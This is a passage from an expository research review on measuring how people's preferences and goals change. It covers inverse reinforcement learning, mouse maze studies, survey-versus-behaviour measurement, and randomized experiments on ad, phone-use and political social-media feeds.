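When the reward can vary over time, v can be different at every step. A researcher could set v to 0 in both states until Friday and then, from Saturday onwards, raise it to 2 in the state where she has practised. The resulting reward describes someone who enjoyed lessons until Thursday and on Friday began taking them to improve her Italian. It fits the record just as well as a reward that never changed, so the apparent change of goals could come only from the researcher's choice of v. Conversely, if her reasons did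 change on Friday, a researcher who assumed fixed goals would see nothing unusual in the record.

Her behaviour can also change while her goals stay the same. Suppose she wants to speak Italian during a holiday that ends on Sunday. A lesson on Sunday evening has no later benefit, so her chance of picking it drops to 31%. Under a model that leaves out planning, the estimate of her liking for lessons would fall from 1 to −0.8. Cao and colleagues point out that many inverse reinforcement learning methods tacitly assume that people ignore the future.

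### Observing someone in several environments

One remedy is to change the consequences of her choices. Suppose the app starts giving her a refresher every morning that leaves her equally prepared whether or not she took a lesson. She will still pick lessons 73% of the time if she enjoys them, but 31% of the time if she takes them only for her Italian. A difference in patience would also help, because with a γ of 0.5, someone who wanted to speak Italian would pick the lesson 55% of the time, while someone who enjoyed lessons would still pick it 73% of the time.

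Cao and colleagues prove that behavior under two sufficiently different environments or discount factors determines the reward up to a constant. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives a test for whether two environments differ enough, based on the rank of a matrix built from their transition probabilities and discount factors. The ordinary app and the app with refreshers pass this test.

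Rolland and colleagues also show that no number of environments is enough if part of the state, such as the weather, changes independently of everything else, including what the person does. If she is happier on sunny days whatever she picks, her choices can't reveal this because she can't choose the weather. This would be a problem for someone trying to measure how well off she is, though not for someone predicting her choices.

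*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) lets the researcher design the environments. The method first finds a person's best and worst states by having her choose between pairs of states. It then has her choose between each remaining state and a gamble between the best and worst. If she is indifferent between a state and a gamble with a 70% chance of the best one, that state's reward is 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. Many of these choices can fit into one environment, so the number of environments needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of states.

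Researchers rarely have that much control, so Amin and Singh also simulated an agent in mazes where the experimenter could only add or remove walls. They tried 100 randomly generated mazes, one at a time. The largest true reward was 10, and even the best single-maze result had an average error of more than 5 for the worst-estimated square. The method assumes that the agent always acts optimally and that its reward depends only on where it is.

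All of these results require the reward to be the same in every environment, which seriously limits their use for studying changing goals. If the user picks lessons 73% of the time in March and 31% of the time after the refreshers start in April, she may have wanted to speak Italian all along, or she may have enjoyed lessons in March and then become bored with them. Giving the refreshers to a random half of users would rule out boredom that would have happened anyway, but the theorems would then require all users to have the same reward function.

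### Choosing among the rewards that fit

Economists face the same ambiguity in dynamic discrete choice models, which describe people who make repeated choices and consider the future, such as John Rust's 1987 model of when the manager of a bus fleet replaced engines. Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar showed in 2002 that choices determine the payoffs in such a model only if the researcher knows the discount factor, the distribution of random influences on choice, and the present and future value of one reference option. *Efficient Inference For Inverse Reinforcement Learning And Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* treats these models and inverse reinforcement learning together and also recovers the reward only after a normalization.

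A common normalization sets the payoff of one option to zero in every state. If the researcher does this for the comedy, the only reward that fits is a constant liking of 1 for lessons. If the user actually wants to speak Italian, this reward still predicts her current choices perfectly but wrongly predicts that she would keep picking lessons 73% of the time after the refreshers start.

Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, instead prefer the explanation with the fewest changes in the reward function. Their algorithm works backwards from the last step to find the longest period that a single reward function can explain, then repeats the search for the period before it. They prove that this finds the smallest possible number of changes in a reasonable amount of computing time. For the user whose holiday ends on Sunday, it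 would find no changes, because fixed goals explain the drop in lessons.

The guarantee concerns the fewest switches that could explain the behaviour, which may be fewer than actually occurred. It also requires knowing the policy exactly. Shehab and colleagues needed a great deal of simulated data to estimate the policy in a test with a grid of 25 squares, 50 time steps and five true switches.

| Simulated trajectories | Average number of switches found |
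|---|---|
| 200,000 | 1.1 |
| 400,000 | 2.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.5 |
| 2,000,000 | 4.1 |
| 4,000,000 | 4.8 |
| 8,000,000 | 5.0 |

With less data, the algorithm fitted the behaviour with fewer switches, so finding no switches in a small dataset is only weak evidence that someone's goals stayed the same. A large platform might have data from eight million users, but pooling it would require assuming that they all had the same goals and changed them at the same times.

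Shehab and colleagues also consider rewards that combine a few shared features, such as being at home or near water, with weights that vary over time. They look for the fewest features that explain the behaviour, using an approximation because the exact problem is hard to solve. In simulations, rewards learned in an open grid predicted behaviour nearly as well as the true reward when the researchers added walls, and slightly less well when some squares became hard to leave. These tests help show whether a method has learned goals or only habits, though the researchers knew that the simulated agent had fixed features and planned optimally.

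### Changing goals in mice

The main tests on real behaviour come from mice. *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior* (Ashwood, Jha and Pillow, 2022) used recordings of two groups of ten mice that explored a 127-location maze in the dark for seven hours. One group was short of water and could drink at one location. The researchers modelled the reward as a mixture of "goal maps", each of which gives every location a value, and assumed that the weights on the maps drift gradually.

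For the thirsty mice, the method found one map centred on the water and another centred on the entrance, or "home". Water was more rewarding at the start of a trip, and home became more rewarding after about six seconds. For the other mice, it found a home map and one that rewarded exploring. The model predicted unseen trips much better than models with a fixed reward. However, Ashwood and colleagues selected about 200 similar trips from each group and fitted one common time course to them, so the result describes how goals typically change during a certain kind of trip and can't show when an individual mouse's goals changed.

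*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency* (Ke, Wu and colleagues, 2025) presents SWIRL, a method that can analyse longer and more varied recordings. It assumes that an animal switches between hidden modes, as in a hidden Markov model, and that each mode has its own reward function. The chance of a switch can depend on the animal's location, and the reward can depend on where the animal has just been. The researchers divided the thirsty mice's movements into 238 sequences of 500 steps and found that three modes fitted best, which they labelled water, home and explore.

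SWIRL also estimated that in explore mode, a mouse already at the water gained more reward from leaving (1.0) than from staying (0.4). This makes sense because the mice could get water only once every 90 seconds, though the researchers hadn't given the model that information. In a simulated grid with known rewards, only the version of SWIRL that included both location-dependent switching and recent history recovered the rewards accurately. A method that leaves out relevant history may therefore misclassify a predictable response to the last few steps as a change of goals.

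It isn't clear whether goals drift or switch suddenly. *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (2023) found that thirsty mice in the same maze moved from a "thirsty" intention to a "tired" one. It also concludes that sudden switches describe animals' behaviour better than smooth drift. *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (2026) reports better predictions than SWIRL on the maze data, with a log-likelihood of −0.65 compared with −0.73 (closer to zero is better). But as with the βu ambiguity, better predictions can't show which goals are correct.

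Evidence beyond the recorded behaviour is more helpful. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) inferred rewards from the movements of mice in an open arena and compared them with measurements of dopamine, a brain chemical involved in reward. The correlation was about 0.3, which suggests that the inferred rewards reflect something real in the animals but leave most of the variation in dopamine unexplained.

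### Applying the methods to people who use AI systems

The mouse studies had several advantages that a study of a recommender would lack. The researchers knew the layout of the maze, which didn't change in response to the mice. They also knew which mice were thirsty because the experiment had restricted their water. And they could estimate a separate reward for each of the maze's 127 locations, which wouldn't work for a platform with millions of videos. *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling* (2025) found that Ashwood and colleagues' method couldn't handle even the continuous movements of a freely moving animal.

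A researcher could adapt SWIRL by letting the chance of a switch depend on the slate a user has just seen instead of an animal's location. The switching rule would then be a transition model, and the researcher might find that users often start wanting to learn Italian after seeing videos about Italy. But the same pattern could appear if the recommender targets those videos at users who are already planning a holiday there.

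Changes in beliefs can also look like changes in goals. In *Inverse Contextual Bandits*, Hüyük and colleagues (2021) model a decision-maker who is still learning which actions bring rewards, and infer how her beliefs change. They apply this to organ transplants, where doctors might change which patients they prioritize as they learn who benefits, while still wanting to save as many lives as possible. Similarly, if the language learner thought that lessons were useless, she would pick them 31% of the time. After discovering that they worked, she would pick them 73% of the time, even though she wanted to speak Italian just as much as before. A chatbot that told her about the benefits of practice could have the same effect.

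It is also unclear how far ahead users plan. Some people avoid clicking on a video they would enjoy because they don't want their feed to fill up with similar ones. Researchers using a model that ignored planning would conclude that these users disliked the video. If the company made the feed less sensitive to clicks, they might start watching such videos without any change in taste. But other users may not consider how their clicks affect the feed, and researchers who modeled them as careful planners would wrongly attribute their clicks to long-term goals.

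The methods also make different assumptions about whether people foresee changes in their own goals. Ashwood and colleagues model mice as planning as if their present goals will last, while Shehab and colleagues model an agent that takes into account rewards it will have only after a switch. Suppose the language learner doesn't enjoy lessons, but from Friday onwards she will value having practised the evening before. If she foresees this, she will start picking lessons 73% of the time on Thursday; otherwise she will wait until Friday. A researcher who assumed the wrong kind of planning would therefore get the date of the change wrong. Someone who takes an opera course to develop a taste for opera may well foresee the change, but someone whose feed is gradually drawing her towards conspiracy theories probably doesn't.

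## Is it better to ask people about their preferences or to watch what they do?

A researcher who wants to know whether the language learner enjoys her lessons or only wants to speak Italian could ask her. She knows things that don't appear in any log. But she may not answer, and if she does, her answer may depend on how the question is worded, what she thinks the researcher wants to hear, or what the app has just shown her.

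### What behaviour measures

Platforms can record clicks and viewing time for nearly every user without interrupting anyone. Watching a documentary also takes time that a person could spend on something else, whereas telling a survey that she would like more documentaries takes almost no effort. A study of AI companions, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), therefore checked people's reports of wanting companionship against a choice that took time. At the end, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to their AI, which the researchers treated as a sign of attachment. The odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high after a month of use as after a single session. However, the researchers didn't randomly assign people to a month or a single session, and some may have said goodbye out of politeness.

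The same behaviour can have several causes. *Mend the Measurement Gap* (Chang, Montazer and colleagues, 2026) points out that someone may watch a video for a long time because she enjoys it or because she is watching passively. She may leave early because she dislikes it or because it quickly gave her what she wanted. Total viewing time also favours long videos, while the share of the video watched favours short ones.

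Different kinds of behaviour can also suggest different preferences. *CLEAR* (2026) looks at Instagram Reels viewers who had declared at least one interest, and compares recommended videos that a system attributed to an interest with other recommended videos. Viewers liked 11.55% of the attributed videos and 9.90% of the others, but they spent 10% less time on the attributed ones and skipped them within three seconds more often. Likes would suggest that people preferred the attributed videos, while viewing time would suggest the opposite.

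People also usually click on or buy an item before they have experienced it. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2022) note in *Recommender systems, ground truth, and preference pollution* that many buyers later give a product one or two stars.

### What people can report

Film ratings provide good evidence for asking people about their preferences. In 2023 and 2024, MovieLens asked members how they expected to rate films they hadn't seen. In *You Know What You Will Like*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) found 551 cases where the member rated the film at least a day later. They compared the members' forecasts with predictions from the site and from recommenders they had trained on up to 33 million ratings.

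| Source of the forecast | Correlation with the later rating | Pairs of a member's films in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| The member | 0.69 | 72% |
| MovieLens | 0.34 | 56% |
| Trained recommenders | 0.54 to 0.59 | 64% to 67% |

The difference in how well members and the trained recommenders ordered films could be due to chance, and the recommenders did at least as well as members on old films with many ratings. But adding the member's forecast to all the machine predictions reduced the mean squared error by 26%, so members knew something that the ratings data lacked. A member might have seen a disappointing trailer, for example.

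This doesn't show that answers measure preferences better than clicks do, because the forecasts and the outcomes were both answers from the same people on the same scale. Members also ignored 98.8% of the prompts, and only about 2% of the forecasts led to a usable rating. People who can forecast a single rating may still be bad at forecasting how their preferences will change. Chen and colleagues cite a 1992 study by Kahneman and Snell in which people mispredicted how repeated exposure to something would change how much they liked it.

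Asking people questions can also help separate their beliefs from their tastes. *The Informational Role of Online Recommendations* (2022) describes a field experiment that recorded people's beliefs about films as well as their choices, and concludes that recommendations influence people in large part by giving them information. Some changes in what people watch may therefore reflect new beliefs about films rather than new tastes.

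The main weakness of surveys is that few people answer them. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey system at Kuaishou, the video company where most of the researchers work. The system attaches a satisfaction question to about 0.5% of views, and users respond to fewer than 2% of these questions, so Kuaishou gets at most 100 answers per million views. The answers agree with behaviour, since satisfied users engaged with the video more than they usually did and dissatisfied users engaged less. But the question appears only after someone has watched for seven seconds or reached the halfway point, so people who swipe away immediately never see it.

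Changes in who responds to a survey can look like changes in preferences. Suppose half of a platform's users are satisfied, and they are twice as likely as the others to respond. Then 67% of respondents will be satisfied. If a new layout makes everyone equally likely to respond, the figure will fall to 50%, even though nobody's satisfaction has changed.

### Disagreement between answers and engagement

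*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll et al., 2023) compared what people said they wanted with what Twitter's engagement-based algorithm selected. In February 2023, the researchers used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each of 806 users. They also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. They then showed the user all these tweets in random order and asked several questions about each one, including whether the user wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter.

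Users rated the algorithm's tweets only slightly higher than the recent ones (by 0.06 standard deviations), and rated its political tweets lower (by 0.18). Twitter's internal experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm than with a chronological feed. Time spent therefore suggested a preference for the algorithm that users' ratings barely supported overall and contradicted for political tweets.

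Milli and colleagues suggest that the algorithm caters to automatic impulses rather than deliberate choices. The tweets it selected expressed more anger than the recent ones, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards political opponents, by 0.24. But people may understate how much they want to see angry political tweets because they are embarrassed or expect researchers to disapprove. The study has no independent measure of what people want, so it can't rule this out.

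The researchers then built a third feed for each user from the ten tweets she said she most wanted. It was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's feed, but mainly because it left out tweets from her political opponents and tweets hostile to her own side. The proportion of tweets hostile to the other side stayed about the same. Showing people the tweets they say they want would therefore not necessarily make a platform less polarizing, although the researchers had only about 20 tweets per user to choose from.

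*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) compares what each person says they want with what they engage with. Young adults spent a minute using a mock feed of eight posts. They also divided ten coins among the posts according to how much similar content they wanted in their ideal feed. The researchers recorded a gap if someone engaged with low-quality news but gave that category at most one coin. An even split would give each post 1.25 coins, so giving one coin isn't strong evidence that someone doesn't want that content. Participants may also have engaged with a post because they objected to it.

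Researchers can instead ask survey participants to donate their viewing histories, but these also have gaps. In *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025), a field experiment during the 2024 US elections, 466 people submitted TikTok data, but only 119 of them submitted any watch history.

### When the system changes the answer

Many sites show people a predicted rating for an item and later ask them to rate it. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues tested whether the prediction affects the rating people give in *Recommender Systems, Consumer Preferences, and Anchoring Effects*. They showed 206 people the same episode of a comedy. They told some that a recommender had predicted they would rate it 4.5 out of 5, and told others it had predicted 1.5, but the researchers had made up both numbers.

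| Prediction | Average rating |
|---|---|
| 4.5, shown before the episode | 3.48 |
| 4.5, shown after the episode | 3.43 |
| None | 3.22 |
| 1.5, shown after the episode | 2.88 |
| 1.5, shown before the episode | 2.78 |

Predictions shown after the episode had about the same effect as predictions shown before it, even though they couldn't have changed how much people enjoyed watching. The predictions therefore probably changed people's answers rather than their experience. When the researchers described the recommender as an early test version, the difference in answers between high and low predictions shrank to 0.25 points, which could be due to chance. This suggests that people used the prediction as information and didn't just move their answers towards any number they saw.

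In another experiment, 61 people rated jokes after seeing predictions that the researchers had raised or lowered by up to 1.5 points. Their ratings moved by an average of 0.35 points for each point of distortion. Suppose a recommender correctly predicts that a user would otherwise rate a film 3, but it displays 4 and she rates the film 3.35. The displayed prediction seems to be wrong by 0.65 points instead of 1. If the site began inflating its predictions between two surveys, a researcher might also conclude that she had come to like such films more.

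Adomavicius and colleagues call this effect "preference pollution". The term implies that people already have a clean preference, but they may partly work out what they like when someone asks them. The journal version of the experiments, *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?* (2013), describes the displayed rating as an anchor for such a "constructed preference". Researchers could investigate by asking people again weeks later without showing them a rating. If the difference remained, a change in preference would be more plausible.

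### Why change is harder to measure than level

Even without such influences, a person may answer 6 one day and 7 the next. A survey's reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people. A survey can be quite reliable at measuring what people want now but still be poor at measuring how much each person has changed.

Suppose a platform surveys the same users in spring and autumn. Each survey has a reliability of 0.8, and the two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.7. If the scores have a variance of 1 each time and the errors are independent, then

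variance of the difference = 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.7 = 0.6

variance from errors = 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4

reliability of the difference = (0.6 − 0.4) / 0.6 = 0.33

The reliability of the difference between two survey scores is (r − c) / (1 − c), where r is the reliability of each survey and c is the correlation between their scores. Most people who liked topic A in spring still like it in autumn, so subtracting the scores removes most of the real variation between people but keeps the errors from both surveys. If the difference has a reliability of one third and a user's score rises by three points more than average, the best guess is that her preference rose by only one point more than average.

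The average change across users is much easier to measure than each person's change. With 10,000 users, the average change in this example has a standard error of only about 0.008, because the errors largely cancel out. Preferences can also change even when the reliability of the difference is low. If a system moved every user by exactly the same amount, that reliability would be zero because everyone's true change would be the same, but the average shift would be easy to detect.

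Behaviour is noisy as well, but platforms can collect a lot more of it. If a user always has a 50% chance of picking A, the difference between her shares of A in two batches of 20 choices has a standard deviation of about 16 percentage points. With batches of 2,000, it falls to 1.6 points. However, her preferences may change while the platform collects that many choices, and extra clicks can't correct for a slate that favours A.

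An error that is the same in both surveys cancels out when one result is subtracted from the other. For example, someone who always gives generous ratings will do so both times. But if her rating habits change between the surveys, the result can look exactly like a change in her preferences.

### When people use the scale differently

A response shift occurs when someone's standard of judgment changes, so that the same preference leads to a different answer. A user might say in spring that she is "very interested" in baking bread. By autumn, the recommender has shown her people who grow their own wheat, and she describes herself as "somewhat interested", even though she cares more about bread than before.

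*Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) contains a possible example. People who had been interviewed about what they wanted from a feed rated all the feeds in the study lower than people in the control condition did, perhaps because the interview had made them think harder about what they wanted. Participants also rated a baseline feed, and the feed based on the interview did better than it did. They approved of 56% of the posts in the interview-based feed, compared with 50% for the baseline. Without this comparison, the lower ratings would have made the interview look harmful.

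Anchoring questions use a similar fixed point, a fictional person whom the researcher describes in each survey. Despite the name, they have nothing to do with displayed ratings. The researcher might describe a woman who watches two bread videos a week and would hardly notice if they disappeared, then ask users to rate her interest in bread as well as their own. Suppose a user gives herself 6 and the fictional woman 4 in spring, then gives herself 6 and the woman 2 in autumn. Her own score hasn't changed, but she has probably raised her standards and become more interested. This conclusion assumes that she judges herself and the fictional woman by the same standard and understands the description the same way both times.

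Tests of measurement invariance look for response shifts by comparing several questions about the same preference. A common model for each question is

answer = a + b × u + error

where u is the preference state, and a and b may differ between questions. Invariance means that each question keeps the same a and b over time. Suppose b is 1, 0.8 and 0.5 for three questions. If u rises by 1, the average answers should rise by 1, 0.8 and 0.5. If the third answer falls instead, people have probably started to interpret that question differently. But a change in standards that raised all three answers in these proportions would pass the test, and the researcher would mistake it for a preference shift. Randomly assigning people to two recommenders wouldn't prevent this mistake if only one of the recommenders changed their standards.

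### One hidden state behind answers and clicks

Survey answers are often more useful for finding out why someone's behaviour changed, and logs for finding out when. A joint model uses both, treating them as noisy signs of the same preference state. It combines a choice model for clicks, a model like the one above for survey answers, and a transition model for how u changes.

Survey answers can help distinguish stronger preferences from more consistent choices. Suppose a user goes from picking A 60% of the time to 75%, and both before and after the change she rates her preference on a scale where zero means indifference. Her expected rating will be 2.71 times as high as before if her preference has strengthened, but the same if she has only become more consistent. This assumes that she uses the scale the same way both times. Surveying even a small sample of users could also provide a check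 on the choice model that Carroll and colleagues had to assume.

With at least three measures, a researcher can estimate how reliable each one is. Suppose survey answers have a correlation of 0.4 with clicks and 0.3 with purchases elsewhere, while clicks and purchases have a correlation of 0.2. If these measures are related to u in a straight line and have nothing else in common, then

reliability of answers = 0.4 × 0.3 / 0.2 = 0.60

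reliability of clicks = 0.4 × 0.2 / 0.3 = 0.27

With only answers and clicks, the single correlation of 0.4 could come from good answers and poor clicks, or the reverse.

The calculation goes wrong if the measures share another cause. For example, if good moods account for 0.1 of the correlation between answers and clicks, the answers' true reliability is only 0.3 × 0.3 / 0.2 = 0.45. Displayed ratings could cause a similar problem by raising both clicks and answers. Both measures would then show a preference shift that hadn't happened.

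Chang and colleagues built a joint model for YouTube Shorts. For each video shown to a viewer, a neural network estimates three hidden quantities: how much she consumes, how actively she responds, and whether her response is positive or negative. The model uses these to predict watch time, likes, dislikes and survey answers. A separate part of the model predicts as much of these outcomes as it can from the video's length, the session and the viewer's general habits, which is meant to leave only the rest for the hidden quantities to explain. In an online experiment, using the model raised one of the platform's main measures of viewer enjoyment by 2.67%.

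This is good evidence that the model helps to rank videos, but it doesn't prove that the hidden quantities correspond to real states of mind. The model assumes that someone's different responses to a video are independent once it has accounted for the hidden quantities, the video's length, the session and the person's habits. During training, it skips missing survey answers rather than treating them as signs of dissatisfaction, but this doesn't correct for differences between people who answer and people who don't. Separating out general habits could also hide a real change, because if a recommender gradually made someone more eager to watch everything, the model might attribute this to habit.

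The model estimates a separate value for each viewing and has no rule for how preferences change. To study change, researchers would need to add a transition model and repeatedly ask the same people the same questions, preferably without showing them predicted ratings. They would also need a comparison group that uses another system.

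## What have randomized experiments on feeds and apps found?

If a platform gives a random half of its users a new feed and leaves the rest with the old one, the later difference between the two groups' average preferences is an estimate of the new feed's average induced shift relative to the old one. The researcher doesn't need to know how preferences change, but she does need a measure of preference that works equally well in both groups.

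But this average leaves much of the transition model undetermined. Suppose that after four weeks, users of the new feed lean towards topic A by 0.4 more than the others. The feed may have added 0.1 a week, or 0.4 in the first week and nothing since. If these patterns continued for a year, the difference would be 5.2 in the first case and still 0.4 in the second. Or a tenth of users may have moved by 4 and the rest not at all. The experiment also compares only two feeds, so we can't use it to predict the effects of a third.

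Clicks are also hard to compare during the treatment because the two groups are shown different items. Some experiments avoid this problem by continuing to observe people after the treatment ends.

### Giving both groups the same system afterwards

*Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes how Google measured "ads blindness", people's tendency to ignore ads after seeing too many poor ones. Showing more ads immediately changes how often people click on them, and the size of this direct effect varies with the season and with other system updates. These variations can hide the changes in users themselves, which are often much smaller.

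Google's solution was a post-period, in which both groups get the same system after an experiment that might last several months. If one group still clicks less, the cause must be the different system it had during the experiment.

Researchers can use a post-period to estimate how quickly preferences fade if they assume a rule of the same form as the A/B user's fading rule, u_next = 0.8u + 0.4s. For example, two groups start at u = 0. For ten weeks, one gets a balanced feed and the other gets a feed that is 75% A, which raises its u to 0.89. Then both get the balanced feed. With β = 1, the second group picks A 71% of the time in the first week of the post-period, 67% in the second and 64% in the third, compared with 50% for the first group. The rate of fading can be estimated from the gap in log-odds, which shrinks by a fifth each week.

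A post-period gives no results until the treatment is over. Google therefore also tracked changes as they happened, using cookies (small files that identify a browser). Every day it picked a fresh random set of browsers that normally had the old system and gave them the new one for that day only. Both these browsers and the long-term treatment group then had the new system, but only the treatment group had a history with it. Hohnhold and colleagues made this comparison for ten changes to the number and ranking of ads. In each case, people's willingness to click moved towards a new level along a curve of roughly this form:

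change after t days = final change × (1 − exp(−kt))

The same learning rate, k, fitted all ten changes reasonably well. The fading rule produces a curve of the same shape, so this is some evidence from real users for a simple transition model. But Google measured groups, not individuals, and the average can change smoothly even if each person changes suddenly, because they may do so on different days.

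The companion paper, Hohnhold and O'Brien's *Focus on the Long-Term* (2015), reports that the quality of the ads people had previously seen or clicked on drove the changes. Partly because of these studies, Google halved the number of ads in its mobile search results over two years. It's hard to see why ad quality would predict the results if they arose only because browsers that keep the same cookie for months belong to unusual people. It's less clear whether the users' preferences changed, because someone who has seen many poor ads may just expect the next one to be poor, which is a change in belief rather than preference.

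Running a clean post-period would be harder on a personalized feed. A recommender that has learned from two groups' different histories will show them different recommendations even if it follows the same policy for both. The remaining difference in clicks would then partly reflect what the system had learned about the users. To avoid this, a platform could erase what the system had learned or show everyone the same standard sets of items.

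### Paying people to use their phones less

Economists have similarly used temporary payments to study habits. For *Digital Addiction* (2021), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song recruited American adults through Facebook and Instagram ads and recorded how long they spent on their phones using Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. The analysis covers 1,933 people. For three weeks in 2020, the researchers paid a random quarter of them $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use.

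The payments cut use by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. The group still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the control group in the first three weeks after the payments ended, and 12 minutes a day less in the next three. The earlier reduction must therefore have changed something that affected their later use.

Allcott and colleagues represent this with a habit stock, H, which builds up with use and decays over time. Each step is three weeks:

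H_next = ρ(H + use)

Each extra minute of H adds λ minutes to current use. The model therefore implies that the effect in the first period after the payments is λρ times the effect during them, so λρ = 19/56. The next period's effect comes from what remains of both earlier reductions, and combining the two equations gives

ρ = 12/19 − 19/56 ≈ 0.3

which makes λ about 1.15. If something made a person use the apps for an extra ten minutes a day for three weeks, she would use them for about 3.4 extra minutes a day in the next three.

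This is a transition model estimated from an experiment, which is rare. But the researchers used two measurements to estimate two numbers, so the model was bound to fit both. It implies an effect of about 8 minutes in the following three weeks, but the study ended before then.

Another part of the experiment is a tougher test. The researchers gave a random 60% of participants a tool for setting daily time limits on their own apps, which initially reduced use by 24 minutes a day. If using the apps less weakens the habit, this effect should grow, and the estimated values imply that it would reach about 41 minutes in the last three weeks of the study. Instead, it shrank to 19 minutes in the final week. Allcott and colleagues suggest that people may have lost the motivation to use the limits, or that habits respond differently to limits than to payments. Under either explanation, the rule estimated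 from payments was not enough to predict the effect of limits.

This matters for the study's best-known result, that people would use these apps 31% less (48 fewer minutes a day) if they had no self-control problems. About half of this reduction comes directly from the 24-minute effect of the limits, and the rest depends on the growth that the model predicts but the experiment didn't find. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) repeat the estimate in a policy brief, *Digital addiction*, but caution that platforms have changed considerably since 2020, for example by adding short videos.

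The lasting effect of the payments could also have causes other than a change in preferences. Participants may have learned to do without the apps, or lost touch with some of their online friends, which would make the apps less useful to them.

The experiment also shows how far people plan ahead, which inverse reinforcement learning has to assume. The researchers announced the payments three weeks early. According to the model, someone who planned carefully would have started cutting down at once, by about 16 minutes a day, to weaken the habit. In the second half of the waiting period, participants cut down by only about 2 minutes a day. Yet they correctly predicted that the effect of the payments would last, so they seem to have understood their habits but not acted on that knowledge.

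### Experiments on political feeds

The largest collaboration between academics and a platform took place on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, moved a random group of consenting users from the usual algorithmic feed to a reverse-chronological one. These users spent substantially less time on the platforms. They saw more political content, more content from untrustworthy sources and, on Facebook, less uncivil content. The researchers detected no effect on their political attitudes or polarization. The Niskanen Center's interview with Guess, *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown*, covers two other experiments from the same collaboration. One reduced how much content people saw from politically like-minded sources and the other removed reshared posts,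 and neither changed attitudes.

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested switching from a chronological feed to an algorithmic one and the reverse. In the summer of 2023, X let users choose between the two. At the start, about 76% of participants were using the algorithmic feed, the default, and the rest were using the chronological one. The researchers paid each person to use a randomly chosen feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the final survey. The table shows the effect, in standard deviations, of switching feeds compared with staying on the same one.

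| Outcome | Switching the algorithm on | Switching it off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| All views on policy and current news (higher is more conservative) | +0.12 | +0.02 |
| Partisanship and hostility towards the other party | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Following conservative accounts | +0.17 | +0.01 |

None of the effects of switching the algorithm off was statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Switching it on had significant effects on all the outcomes except partisanship and hostility, but these effects were fairly small. For example, 25% of those who switched it on thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. The changes seem to have occurred mainly among Republicans and independents.

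A significant result in one group and a non-significant one in another don't prove that the effects differ. If switching on and switching off had equal and opposite effects, the two estimates would add up to roughly zero. For all views on policy and news, they add up to 0.14, with a standard error of about 0.05 (calculated from the published estimates and P values), so the asymmetry in attitudes is unlikely to be due to chance. For engagement, the sum is 0.085 with a standard error of about 0.065, so the effect on behaviour may well be symmetric.

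*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect of moving particular posts within a feed, rather than switching the whole algorithm. The 10-day experiment included 1,256 people who used X during the 2024 presidential campaign. A language model identified posts that expressed antidemocratic attitudes or hostility towards political opponents, and software moved them up or down in each person's feed as it loaded. This changed affective polarization, which is how much people dislike the other party compared with their own. The experiment didn't need X's cooperation, so other academics could use the same method to test other kinds of content.

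### What the asymmetry implies for a transition model

The fading rule can't produce the pattern that Gauthier and colleagues found. Suppose a chronological feed is balanced and an algorithmic one is 75% A. Under the rule, someone who has settled at u = 0 on the chronological feed will rise by 0.79 in the seven weeks after switching the algorithm on, and someone who has settled at u = 1 on the algorithmic feed will fall by the same amount in the seven weeks after switching it off. Any rule in which preferences approach a level set by the current feed at a constant rate has this symmetry. So a researcher who fitted such a rule to people switching the algorithm on would wrongly predict a change of the same size in people switching it off.

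Alternatively, the algorithm might change people in a way that doesn't fade. Gauthier and colleagues favour an explanation based on the accounts people follow. Participants who switched the algorithm on began to follow more conservative activists, and their chronological feeds would then have contained 9 percentage points more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who hadn't switched. Someone who later turns the algorithm off still sees posts from those accounts. In the A/B example, if she has followed enough accounts that her chronological feed is also 75% A, switching to it won't reduce her lean, even though her lean would fade without the exposure.

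A transition model for a social network therefore needs to include the list of accounts a person follows as well as her preferences. Without the list, the lasting effect will look like a permanent change in what she wants. Making her unfollow the new accounts would help distinguish the two explanations. Experiments in which people leave a platform come close to this, because they remove the accounts along with the algorithm. Gauthier and colleagues point out that leaving Facebook in 2018 reduced political polarization. Leaving Facebook or Instagram in 2020 lowered reported support for Trump, although this result didn't meet the significance threshold that the researchers had set in advance. Both findings fit the idea that continued exposure sustains the effects, but they come from other platforms.

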